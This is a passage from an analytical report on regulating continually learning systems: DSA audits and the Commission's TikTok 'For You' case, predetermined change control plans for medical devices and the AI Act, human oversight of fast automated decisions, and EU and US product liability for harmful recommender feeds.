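Experiments can also put people at risk. TikTok once withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that the group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His death alone cannot show what effect the changes would have had. But the control group in such an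 experiment goes without protection that the firm already suspects it needs, so an auditor who could order experiments would need strict rules for stopping them. It would often be better to start by demanding the results of experiments the firm has already run.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA requires yearly outside audits of very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It does not cover a hotel chain's pricing system or a hospital's software, so any duty to audit those would have to come from another law.

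The cycle starts with the platform's own assessment. Article 34, reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, requires the platform to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of its service, including its algorithms. Chapman and Steinberg list four categories of risk: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm to public health and minors, including their mental wellbeing. The platform must repeat the assessment at least once a year, and before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A continually learning feed can change a great deal without a new feature, so in practice the yearly deadline may be the only one that applies.

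Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks the platform has found. The measures can include changes to the recommender system, default settings or app design. Because they must be effective, a platform cannot comply merely by having a long list of safeguards.

The next requirement is an independent audit under Article 37. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, the platform must pay for an audit at least once a year and give the auditors all relevant data and access to its premises. Their opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". For either of the last two, they add recommendations, and the platform has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out. It can refuse a recommendation if it explains why and sets out any alternative measures it has taken.

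The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets out the detailed audit rules, also provides for auditors to have access to algorithms and test environments and for the platform's staff to explain them. In principle, auditors can therefore learn much more than a test account reveals.

Article 40 gives regulators and researchers access to information about a platform. The Commission, the EU's executive, can require a platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender. The national regulator where the platform is established, which for TikTok is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, can do the same. A regulator could use this power to ask for the results of A/B tests and for a feed's reward and horizon, which the "main parameters" in the terms and conditions may leave out.

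Researchers can apply to that national regulator for access to internal data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The platform has 15 days to object that it lacks the data or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides within another 15 days. Article 40 gives researchers no express right to change what users see, so they can study the records of a platform's experiments but cannot require it to run new ones.

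Researchers, including those at non-profit bodies, are also entitled to data that anyone can see on the platform, but even this has been difficult to enforce. EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) describes the Commission's preliminary view that TikTok and Meta failed to give researchers adequate access to public data.

### TikTok and the rabbit hole

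The Commission has tested these requirements most directly on TikTok's "For You" feed. It opened proceedings on 19 February 2024, and Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny* lists the "rabbit hole effect" among their subjects. In this effect, a user who lingers on videos about sadness or weight loss gets more of them, watches those too, and ends up with a feed that shows little else.

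TikTok described this risk in a risk report it published in 2025, which Isola (2026) examined in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* TikTok called the problem "Concentrated Content" and acknowledged that repeated viewing could harm people even if every video followed its rules. But it rated the problem only as part of a wider category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also covered extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rated the category's severity as medium-high and its probability as "likely", and concluded that TikTok's safeguards reduced the overall risk from medium-high to medium.

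A single rating for so many problems makes it hard to tell how serious TikTok thought rabbit holes were, or whether it thought they were worse for minors than for adults. Isola found little information about how often similar videos follow the first one a user watches, whether they become more extreme, and whether they keep the user on the app longer.

TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", software that avoids recommending a run of similar videos on sensitive themes such as extreme dieting. The company did not disclose how much repetition it allows, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". The exact limit matters because a rule against two dieting videos in a row, for example, would still permit 100 of them in a session of 200.

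TikTok supported its medium rating by counting videos it had removed. Between July 2024 and March 2025, after user reports, it removed 20,766 videos under its suicide and self-harm policy and 57,325 under its dangerous activities and challenges policy. But dispersion deals with videos that break no rule and stay on the platform. TikTok could remove twice as many forbidden videos without changing how many permitted dieting videos a particular teenager sees. As Isola points out, the removals don't show whether a user is still getting a fifth video on the same theme.

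TikTok also reported that 2,619,937 users in the EU had set up filters for keywords or hashtags by March 2025. That is at most about 6% of its monthly users there, since a very large platform has at least 45 million. The figure does not measure whether the filters improved users' feeds.

A better test would take each user's last few hundred videos, find the largest share devoted to one sensitive theme, and compare that share between users with and without dispersion. TikTok had a control group, so it probably once had the data for a similar test.

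The Commission announced its preliminary findings on 6 November 2026. They concern both the risk assessment and the safeguards, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), which quotes the press release at length, gives the Commission's reasoning. The feed treats watching and liking as signs of interest, even when the subject may be distressing, and gives more weight to viewing time than to users' requests to see less of something. This is the kind of behavioural feedback Gilbert and colleagues describe.

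Investigators chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, so that the case would be about repetition rather than content removal. Martin reports that they studied some 20,000 videos, with advice from mental health and system design specialists, and also obtained internal documents and data. They concluded that dispersion didn't work, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. One official said they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

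That remark is encouraging for anyone who wants to audit a system too complicated to understand by reading it. But the Commission is keeping its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how many real users fall into rabbit holes or how badly they suffer. The legal case under Articles 34 and 35 depends on whether TikTok assessed the risk diligently and acted on it effectively, not on the extent of the harm. A platform can fail on both counts before anybody has proved that its feed made a particular person ill.

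The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, to make its controls easier to find and use, to test the algorithm regularly, and to "disable viewing time as an indicator for recommending content". In RL terms, the last demand could mean removing viewing time from the state, so that the system no longer receives data on how long a user watched earlier videos, or from the reward, so that it is no longer rewarded for keeping them watching. If TikTok changed only the state, the system could still learn from likes and comments which themes hold a person's attention.

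TikTok rejects the findings. A spokesperson said the Commission had made "a series of statements that are fundamentally inaccurate" and had misrepresented how the platform works and its commitment to safety. TikTok says its users have direct and intuitive control over what they see. It could use its own logs to support that claim by showing how much of a theme remains in people's feeds a day, a week and a month after they tap "not interested".

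In a round-up on 30 November, the European Commission (2026) still listed the breach as preliminary. TikTok can inspect the evidence and reply in writing, and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, will give its view. The Commission may then adopt a formal decision and fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Neither TikTok nor its parent company, ByteDance, publishes that figure, so the largest possible fine is unknown.

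The investigation took 991 days to reach preliminary findings. A feed retrained every night would have gone through almost a thousand versions in that time. Later cases may move faster because the Commission had to build its testing tools during this investigation. It has said it is looking beyond TikTok.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious weakness of the yearly audits is that the platform chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The DSA therefore bars auditors from selling the platform other services related to the audited matters for a year before and after the audit, from auditing it for more than ten consecutive years, and from accepting fees that depend on the result. These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but an auditor can still have a reason to please the platform for up to ten years. A regulator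 could address this more directly by appointing the auditor and billing the platform.

Changing how auditors are appointed would not fix a deeper problem. Under the Commission's audit rules, auditors take their criteria from the benchmarks that the platform uses to monitor its own compliance. If a platform meets its benchmarks but the auditor doubts them, the conclusion should be "positive with comments", according to the preamble. Suppose a platform measures how well it protects mental health by whether it removes forbidden videos within a day. An auditor could confirm that it meets this standard and add a comment about lawful videos being shown repeatedly, but would still have to return a positive conclusion. Auditors choose their own methods and can use outside evidence, so a determined auditor could still write a comment that embarrasses the platform.

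Platforms also complain that nobody has told them what would be good enough. Slaughter and May, a law firm, notes that the Commission has published guidance on protecting minors under Article 28 but none on Articles 34 and 35. A firm can therefore be fined up to 6% of turnover for missing a standard that it learns about during the investigation. Dittmer criticises the same vagueness because it leaves regulators to prove that a platform has failed. She wants binding design standards that companies must prove they meet.

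A broad duty has some merit because lawmakers could not have listed every way a feed might go wrong, and a published limit, such as no more than three dieting videos in twenty, would encourage a platform to train its system to stop at exactly three. But a regulator can be much more specific without publishing its tests. It could require every report to include each user group's exposure to repeated themes, the results of A/B tests on each safeguard, and the number of people not included in those tests. Platforms would then know what to measure, and auditors would have something better to check than the platform's own benchmarks.

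Some critics worry more that risk assessments and audits lend respectability to systems that deserve none. In 2025 EU regulators published their first overview of systemic risks, which relied on data from the platforms. According to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*, the overview considered the platforms' management of those risks generally effective. A year later the Commission did its own examination of TikTok and reached the opposite view. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) urges the Board to examine platforms' assessments critically and to use research by academics and civil society groups.

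Repetition alone doesn't seem to improve the reports. *From First to Second Iteration*, a study by the European civil society organisations Liberties and EPD, found no substantive progress between the first and second rounds in how platforms dealt with risks to elections and public debate. A platform can still point to two years of assessments and audits when someone accuses it of negligence.

The audit rules describe audits as only one source of information among several, and the TikTok case shows that the Commission can still act after a company files a risk report. A harder objection to answer is that Articles 34 and 35 address only how to make a service safer, on the assumption that it will continue. An annual list of improvements is the wrong response if a system should not make a certain kind of decision at all.

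Audits can still supply the evidence for a ban. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired that provision.

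## The case for approving in advance how a system may change

An audit examines a system that people are already using. Medical device regulators usually want evidence before a product can be sold, and their approval covers the version that the manufacturer tested. A continually learning system soon differs from that version. If its decision rule changes every week, a year after approval patients are relying on a device that has been updated 52 times.

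A regulator could approve in advance how a system may change. The manufacturer would state what may change, by how much, and which tests a new version must pass. It could then release any version that met those terms without asking again. The other options are to require the manufacturer to freeze the system before sale or to review every change. Freezing the system would keep the approval accurate, but the system could never learn from its patients. Reviews that took months could not keep up with a device that changed every week.

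Advance approval is attractive because the manufacturer has to show a change is safe before it reaches anybody, whereas a yearly audit may find the problem after months of use. Drug regulation offers a precedent. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepts protocols in which a company describes a planned change to a medicine, assesses the risk to the product's quality, and explains how it will show that the old and new versions are comparable. A drug company can list its changes one by one, but the manufacturer of a learning system has to describe a range of them because nobody specifies each change the system makes.

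### What a change plan contains

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls the document a predetermined change control plan. It reviews the plan together with the manufacturer's application to sell the device (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). The agency also explains when a change still needs a new application and provides a flowchart for deciding (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

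The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, details the contents of such a plan in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). A plan starts with a description of the changes, the reason for each one and the limits on it. The manufacturer specifies whether the software makes a change automatically or a person has to act, and whether every device gets the same change or each one adapts to its own clinic or patient. All the changes must stay within the device's original intended use.

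Next, the protocol for testing the changes sets out the data, methods and pass marks. The pass marks should be quantitative, statistically sound, suited to the risk and clinically meaningful. The manufacturer also needs a way to keep failed changes from reaching users and a way to tell users about the changes that pass. Finally, an impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

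Plans are optional, and not every country accepts them. They also move work to the start of the approval process, since the manufacturer has to predict its changes and the regulator has to review a more complicated application. If the manufacturer later revises the plan, it will probably need a new authorisation.

### A hypothetical insulin pump

Suppose a pump for people with type 1 diabetes reads a glucose sensor every five minutes and sets the insulin dose. Too much insulin can kill a patient within hours, while too little usually causes harm over years. The pump's reward is one point for each reading between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre, and minus ten for each reading below 70.

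The manufacturer plans two kinds of change. Every three months, its engineers retrain the starting rule on data from all patients, test it and send it to every pump. Between these releases, each pump automatically adjusts its doses to suit its owner, staying within 20% of the level the doctor set. The plan doesn't allow the manufacturer to start selling the pump for young children if the original approval covered only adults, because that would change the pump's intended use.

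Suppose patients on the authorised version have low glucose, meaning below 70 mg/dL, 2% of the time. The protocol allows a new version only if a trial rules out, with 95% confidence, an increase of more than 0.5 percentage points, or about seven minutes a day. In the first trial, the estimated increase is 0.2 points, with a confidence interval from −0.3 to 0.7. The manufacturer can't release the update because the interval extends above 0.5, even though the estimate is below it. A larger trial might narrow the interval enough to show whether the update meets the limit.

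A careless protocol would compare each version only with the one before it. If the trials were large enough, five successive versions could each pass while adding 0.4 percentage points to the time patients spend with low glucose, raising it from 2% to 4%. IMDRF guards against this by expecting the changed software to keep meeting the performance requirements of the version that the regulator authorised.

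The personal adjustments need a different kind of test. With 100,000 pumps in use, there could be 100,000 different decision rules, and nobody can run a trial of each. But only one number varies, and only by 20% in either direction, so the manufacturer can test the extremes before sale. If every pump could retrain a whole neural network, the manufacturer would have no comparable way to test the range of possible results. A change plan therefore suits systems that can change only within narrow limits as they learn, and it gives engineers a reason to build in those limits.

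The impact assessment might show that the two kinds of change interact. If a new release gives 10% more insulin, and a pump is already giving the maximum 20% above the doctor's level, the patient gets 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32 times that level, although each change passed its own test. The manufacturer could solve this by capping the total or by resetting the personal adjustment after each release.

The plan also has to cover what the pump does while it is learning. *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) points out that a system that learns by trial and error may have to make a mistake to learn to avoid it. A rule about which versions the manufacturer may release would not protect a patient from a harmful experimental dose. The manufacturer would have to restrict exploration to doses a doctor would consider safe.

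It has not been established whether any authorised device already learns continually in use. An authorised change plan would not prove that one does, because the plan might cover only retraining that engineers do by hand. Evidence that a device adapts to its owner would not prove it either, because a pump could recalculate a patient's usual dose each week with a fixed formula, which would be control feedback rather than learning. The case for using these plans with continual learning therefore depends on how well the plans are designed, since there is no known record of results to support it.

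Researchers who test RL in health apps already work in a way that would suit a change plan. Gazi and colleagues describe a cycle in which the system learns during one deployment, then people analyse the data and revise the system for the next. The revision matters because patients differ between deployments and health technology can change substantially within a few years. A plan could set limits on the learning within each deployment and tests for the revision between them.

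### The European rules

The EU's AI Act has a similar arrangement for systems it classes as high-risk. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the provider did not plan in that assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act's text with this year's amendments.

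A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* exempts changes to a system that continues to learn if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the preamble, adds that the original assessment must have covered these changes. Like the FDA's plans, the provision lets a system learn within limits that the provider has already justified.

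The FDA reviews a change plan itself, whereas in Europe an outside body checks many medical devices but providers assess most other high-risk systems themselves. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms that biometric systems are currently the only stand-alone high-risk systems that may need an outside assessment. A company selling hiring software can therefore write and approve its own change plan. A regulator may examine the plan later, but the software may have rejected thousands of people by then.

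Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. Suppose a hiring system underrates applicants who have taken career breaks. The employer rarely hires them, so the system gets few records of how well they work, and the error persists after each update. The employer could correct it by interviewing some low-scoring applicants at random, which is a form of exploration.

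The same error can arise if engineers retrain the system by hand every night. But the preamble describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", so a firm that retrains by hand might argue that the specific duty on feedback loops doesn't apply to it. The gap is serious if most commercial systems learn through retraining. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness.

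None of the main high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and the amendments postponed them. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear how this exemption applies to a system that keeps learning. Its provider could argue that the design is the same because the reward and the learning algorithm have not changed, even if the decision rule changes daily. The Act's original preamble equates a significant change with a substantial modification. But whether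 a modification is substantial depends on what the provider planned in its first conformity assessment, which an older system may never have had. Until a court or regulator settles the point, providers have an incentive to launch before the deadline.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, which National Law Review summarises as including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An ordinary video or shopping feed is not high-risk, but a recommender can be if somebody uses it for a listed purpose, such as targeting job advertisements. Software that allocates work according to people's behaviour or personal traits can also count as high-risk. A dispatch system would probably qualify if it favours drivers with certain habits, but might not if it considers only place and time.

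If a high-risk system is part of a very large platform, the European Union examines it first through the DSA's risk assessments and audits. The amendments also narrow the rules for AI in products. Software that only improves performance or efficiency, which includes many industrial uses of RL, no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

### The case against freezing

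Behdin and colleagues argue that a frozen system usually won't stay as good as it was when it was tested. If it did, there would be no need to approve changes in advance. They accept that some systems can stop learning, such as a checkers program that has provably solved the game. But most deployed systems face a world too complicated to master during training. If such a system still receives a reward after launch, the reward shows where its rule is going wrong, but a frozen system doesn't use that information.

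They give four reasons why a fixed rule stops fitting the world. The system's own actions change its surroundings, outside conditions change, people revise the goal, and situations arise that weren't in the training data. All four could happen with the insulin pump. A patient might start eating larger meals because the pump handles them well, gain weight, get a new glucose target from a doctor, and then catch an infection unlike anything in the training data.

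Retraining the system from time to time helps, but its performance falls until someone notices, recovers after the update and then falls again. Behdin and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simulated pendulum that a controller must swing up and keep upright. One controller kept learning throughout 250,000 steps. The other used a fixed copy of the learner's rule, which the researchers updated every 30,000 steps. On an ordinary pendulum, the copies eventually did as well as the learner. When the researchers simulated a rusting joint by raising the friction over time, the copies fell behind because they hadn't learned to push hard enough. The same trend appeared across 30 runs.

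The experiment shows that a frozen rule can decay even when it is regularly replaced. It doesn't show how quickly a medical device or a lending system would decay, since the researchers chose how fast the joint rusted, and more frequent copies would presumably have narrowed the gap. They acknowledge that tuning the learning rate might also reduce it. A falling pendulum hurts no one, and mistakes in their commercial examples, Lyft and Cursor Tab, usually do little harm.

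Behdin and colleagues answer the safety objection by arguing that a fixed system can be tested thoroughly before launch, but afterwards it either gets worse or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. They recommend continual monitoring and a fallback rule that can take over if the learner behaves unexpectedly. This is a good argument against assuming that a fixed system is safe, but a weaker one for letting a system decide when and how to update itself, which they would prefer to updates that depend on human judgement. A regulator who accepts that fixed systems get worse could instead require regular retraining, with a test before each release.

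Their position also applies only where the reward is trustworthy. If the pump's sensor starts to read too high, the pump may give too much insulin and then learn from false readings that the dose was right. In lending, a bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Continual learning is easiest to justify when feedback is quick and accurate, which it often isn't in high-stakes decisions.

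Article 72 of the AI Act addresses decay by requiring providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, whether the system is frozen or still learning. The Commission was going to issue a compulsory template for the monitoring plan, but the 2026 amendments replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. A useful plan for the pump would track how long each group of patients spends with low glucose and specify the level at which the manufacturer must act.

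### Overseeing decisions that are too fast to review

Even a well-tested system will make some bad decisions, and people may not be able to catch them. Whittlestone and colleagues give the example of a system that adjusts a building's energy use and may make too many small decisions for anyone to practically review, even afterwards. The insulin pump makes 288 decisions a day, so 100,000 pumps make 28.8 million. If a reviewer spent ten seconds on each decision and worked eight hours a day, the manufacturer would need 10,000 reviewers.

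Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and halt it in a safe state. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so the Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. Whittlestone and colleagues suggest keeping oversight meaningful without such approval through operating limits in the design, monitoring with the power to intervene, and review after the event.

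A hard limit is a rule that the learning process cannot alter. The pump might have separate software that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum, and the manufacturer can test that software once and leave it unchanged. The limit has to cover the total dose over time as well as each single dose. A maximum of 0.2 units every five minutes would still allow 2.4 units in an hour, which could be dangerous for a small patient.

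Automatic fallback takes over when something looks wrong. In the building example, the system could switch itself off and alert a person if energy use crossed a threshold. A pump can't just switch off, because a patient with type 1 diabetes may become seriously ill after several hours without insulin. It would need to return to a simple dosing schedule set by the doctor, or pause briefly if glucose was falling. The fallback also needs regular checks, because if the patient's needs have changed since the doctor set the schedule, it may have decayed in the way Behdin and colleagues describe.

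Afterwards, reviewers can concentrate on a random sample of decisions and on every case that triggered a limit. Their review comes too late for the first patient who is harmed, but it can protect others if they have the power to suspend learning and restore an earlier version. They also need a record of the rule that made each decision, because the system may have changed it since.

Whittlestone and colleagues leave open whether such measures are enough, or whether some systems should not be used until oversight improves. They expect commercial pressure to lead firms to trust the machine rather than wait for slow human input. In 2021 they found that governance proposals had not addressed how to oversee systems that keep learning. The AI Act now does so in part, but its approach works best where engineers can measure danger as it develops. Doctors know roughly what glucose level is dangerous,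 so the pump's manufacturer can build an alarm around it. A lender has no equivalent number for a single loan application. Each refusal may look reasonable, and a bias against one group may become visible only when somebody compares thousands of decisions.

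## The case for liability when harm occurs

A regulator who approves changes in advance has to know which tests a system should pass. Supporters of liability would leave that judgement to the firm and make it pay for the damage if it judges badly. The firm has the logs, its experimental results and the engineers who chose the reward, so it is best placed to find a cheap way to prevent harm. Liability gives it a financial reason to look for one. It also compensates victims, which audits and change plans do not.

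### A run of distressing videos

Suppose a video feed is trained with minutes watched as its reward. After falling out with her friends, a 15-year-old watches a few videos about loneliness to the end. The feed learns that such videos hold her attention, and 300 of the next 400 it shows her are about sadness and despair. She becomes depressed and needs treatment. Every video is lawful, and nobody at the firm chose the sequence or knew about it.

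Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes use the Hand formula, named after Judge Learned Hand, which treats a firm as careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a limit on repetition would cost the firm $2 million a year in lost advertising. A million teenagers use the feed, and the limit would prevent a $50,000 illness in one in 10,000 of them. The expected saving is 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × $50,000 = $5 million, so the firm is negligent if it omits the limit. If the limit cost $8 million, the firm would not be negligent, and the 100 teenagers it would have protected would bear their own losses.

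Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care. It would still adopt the limit if it cost $2 million and reject it if it cost $8 million, but in the second case it would owe the teenagers $5 million. To find negligence, a court has to work out what the limit would have cost and how much harm it would have prevented, and the firm has most of that information. Under strict liability, the firm does the calculation itself, and it gains by finding precautions that no judge would have thought of. The argument that firms know their systems best therefore supports strict liability more than negligence.

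Strict liability for products usually still requires a defect. A design defect is a danger in the plan of the product, rather than a fault in one copy, and American courts often ask whether a safer design was practical. The firm's engineers chose to reward minutes, gave the feed access to her viewing history and set no limit on repetition. Those were design choices, even though the firm could object that nobody designed the run of 300 videos. A feed with such a limit would be the safer alternative, and the firm could test it.

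Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable firm would have anticipated that kind of harm, even if it would not have predicted this girl or these videos. TikTok acknowledged in its own risk report that repeated viewing of permitted videos could hurt people, so a rival would struggle to claim that such harm was unforeseeable. A Reward Report that listed the risk would be similar evidence.

The hardest part of the girl's case is likely to be proving causation, the link between the defect and the damage. Her lawyers would have to show that she would probably have stayed well, or been less ill, if the feed had limited repetition.

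### What the new EU law covers

The EU imposes strict liability for defective products. Its new Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, even if the user pays nothing for it (European Union, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024). Its preamble extends this to software that people use over the internet (European Union, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council on liability*, 2024).

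That seems to cover a video app, but the preamble excludes information, such as the content of media files, and services as such. A platform could argue that the videos harmed the girl, or that its feed is a service. Her lawyers would reply that they are suing over how the software selected the videos. The law does not yet apply, so courts have not settled the point.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Article 7 requires courts to consider, among other things, the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. Under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes, although learning is not a defect in itself.

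A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence would have been ideal for makers of continually learning systems, but the European Union has removed it for software that the manufacturer still controls, which includes software it can update. The maker of an insulin pump that learned to give dangerous doses could not escape liability by showing that the pump was safe when it went on sale.

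Most countries keep another defence, which lets a manufacturer avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anybody to discover the defect. The firm's own knowledge is irrelevant, so a platform could not use this defence merely because it had never looked for long runs of similar videos. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine countries that keep the defence, including Germany, while Finland's draft law leaves it out.

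Products that reached the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 law, but the European Union treats a product as newly released if continuous learning modifies it substantially. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and must also alter or increase the danger. An old feed that learned to send teenagers distressing sequences might therefore come under the new law. The platform could argue that this is not a substantial change, because the feed has always shown people whatever holds their attention.

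The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. Injury includes medically recognised harm to psychological health. Purely economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves, though victims may be able to claim under other laws. This is how the rules would probably apply to some of the people whom learning systems affect:

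| Person | Harm | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with an insulin pump | Injury from an overdose | Yes |
| Teenager with a video feed | Depression that a doctor has diagnosed | Yes, if a defect in the software caused it |
| Teenager with a video feed | A few unhappy weeks | Probably not |
| Ride-hailing driver | Lower earnings | No |
| Hotel guest | A higher price | No |
| Job applicant | A discriminatory rejection | No |

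Many of the best-documented RL systems set prices or allocate work, so the new law does little for the people these systems are most likely to harm.

### Evidence and presumptions

The girl must prove the defect, her illness and the link between them, but she cannot examine the feed. If she shows that her claim is plausible, perhaps with her viewing history and a doctor's diagnosis, Article 9 requires the court to order the firm to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. This could include its logs and the results of A/B tests on limiting repetition. The court can protect trade secrets, but if the firm fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product is defective.

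Under another presumption in Article 10, the girl need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. According to the preamble, she does not have to explain how the AI system works. A court will also presume causation if she proves a defect that typically causes her kind of illness.

A product is also presumed defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage suffered. A final decision that TikTok had breached the Digital Services Act might help claimants, although TikTok could argue that the Act does not contain product safety rules. Firms can rebut all these presumptions. A platform might do so with a good experiment showing that limits on repetition made no difference to teenagers' health, so it has a reason to run such an experiment.

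These rights depend on national laws, which each member state must pass by 9 December 2026. By about August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the governing coalition's press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the German rules take effect on 9 December. At least four states have therefore passed laws, and others may have done so since August.

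Private parties generally cannot sue each other under an EU directive until the state has turned it into national law, so a claimant in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older rules. The new national laws will also vary. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to use the presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult. Denmark's draft lets courts order a firm to compile new documents from its existing information, while Finland's would only let them order how a firm presents the evidence it already has.

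The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made it easier to prove claims under national negligence rules, which can cover harms such as discrimination. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talked with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the resulting gaps and the case for a new attempt. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the centrist parties were divided in October over reviving the rules.

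### The Los Angeles verdict

American courts have already tried a case similar to that of the 15-year-old. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM or Kaley, said a childhood addiction to social media had worsened her mental health problems. She sued Meta (which owns Instagram), Google (which owns YouTube), TikTok and Snap. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that TikTok and Snap settled for undisclosed sums before the trial. Her case was a bellwether, which lawyers use to see how juries respond to arguments shared by many other plaintiffs.

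She claimed that the companies had designed their platforms negligently and failed to warn users of the risks. Her lawyers focused on design because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, protects platforms from liability for what other people post. The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, let the case go ahead. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand* (2026) quotes her view that the claims concerned "product design and other non-speech issues". During the five-week trial, the companies' lawyers repeatedly objected that evidence was about content rather than design.

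The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours (Smith, 2026, *Legal expert calls verdict in social media addiction trial a promising development*). On 25 March 2026 it found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming Kaley. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Meta's share of the total was 70%, or $4.2 million, and YouTube's was $1.8 million. Kaley had asked for $1 billion in punitive damages (Jarrett, 2026). Goldman (2026) points out in *Comments on the Jury Verdict in the Los Angeles Social Media Addiction* that the jury was not unanimous, so another jury might have decided differently.

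The lawsuit attacked the platforms' recommendation algorithms, autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications, but the reported findings concern the platforms as a whole. *Design on Trial* (Rossini, 2026) describes a finding of negligence in their "design and operation", together with the failure to warn. There is no reported finding that the recommendation algorithm, or any of the other three features, was at fault by itself. A juror could have objected to autoplay, which starts the next video without asking, and seen nothing wrong with how YouTube chose that video.

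This limits what makers of learning systems can learn from the verdict. An engineer can remove autoplay or infinite scroll without retraining anything, and both work in much the same way for every user. The girl who saw 300 distressing videos would have to win a claim about the part of the feed that learned to pick them. The Los Angeles jury may have believed that such a feed is negligently designed, but its verdict does not establish that.

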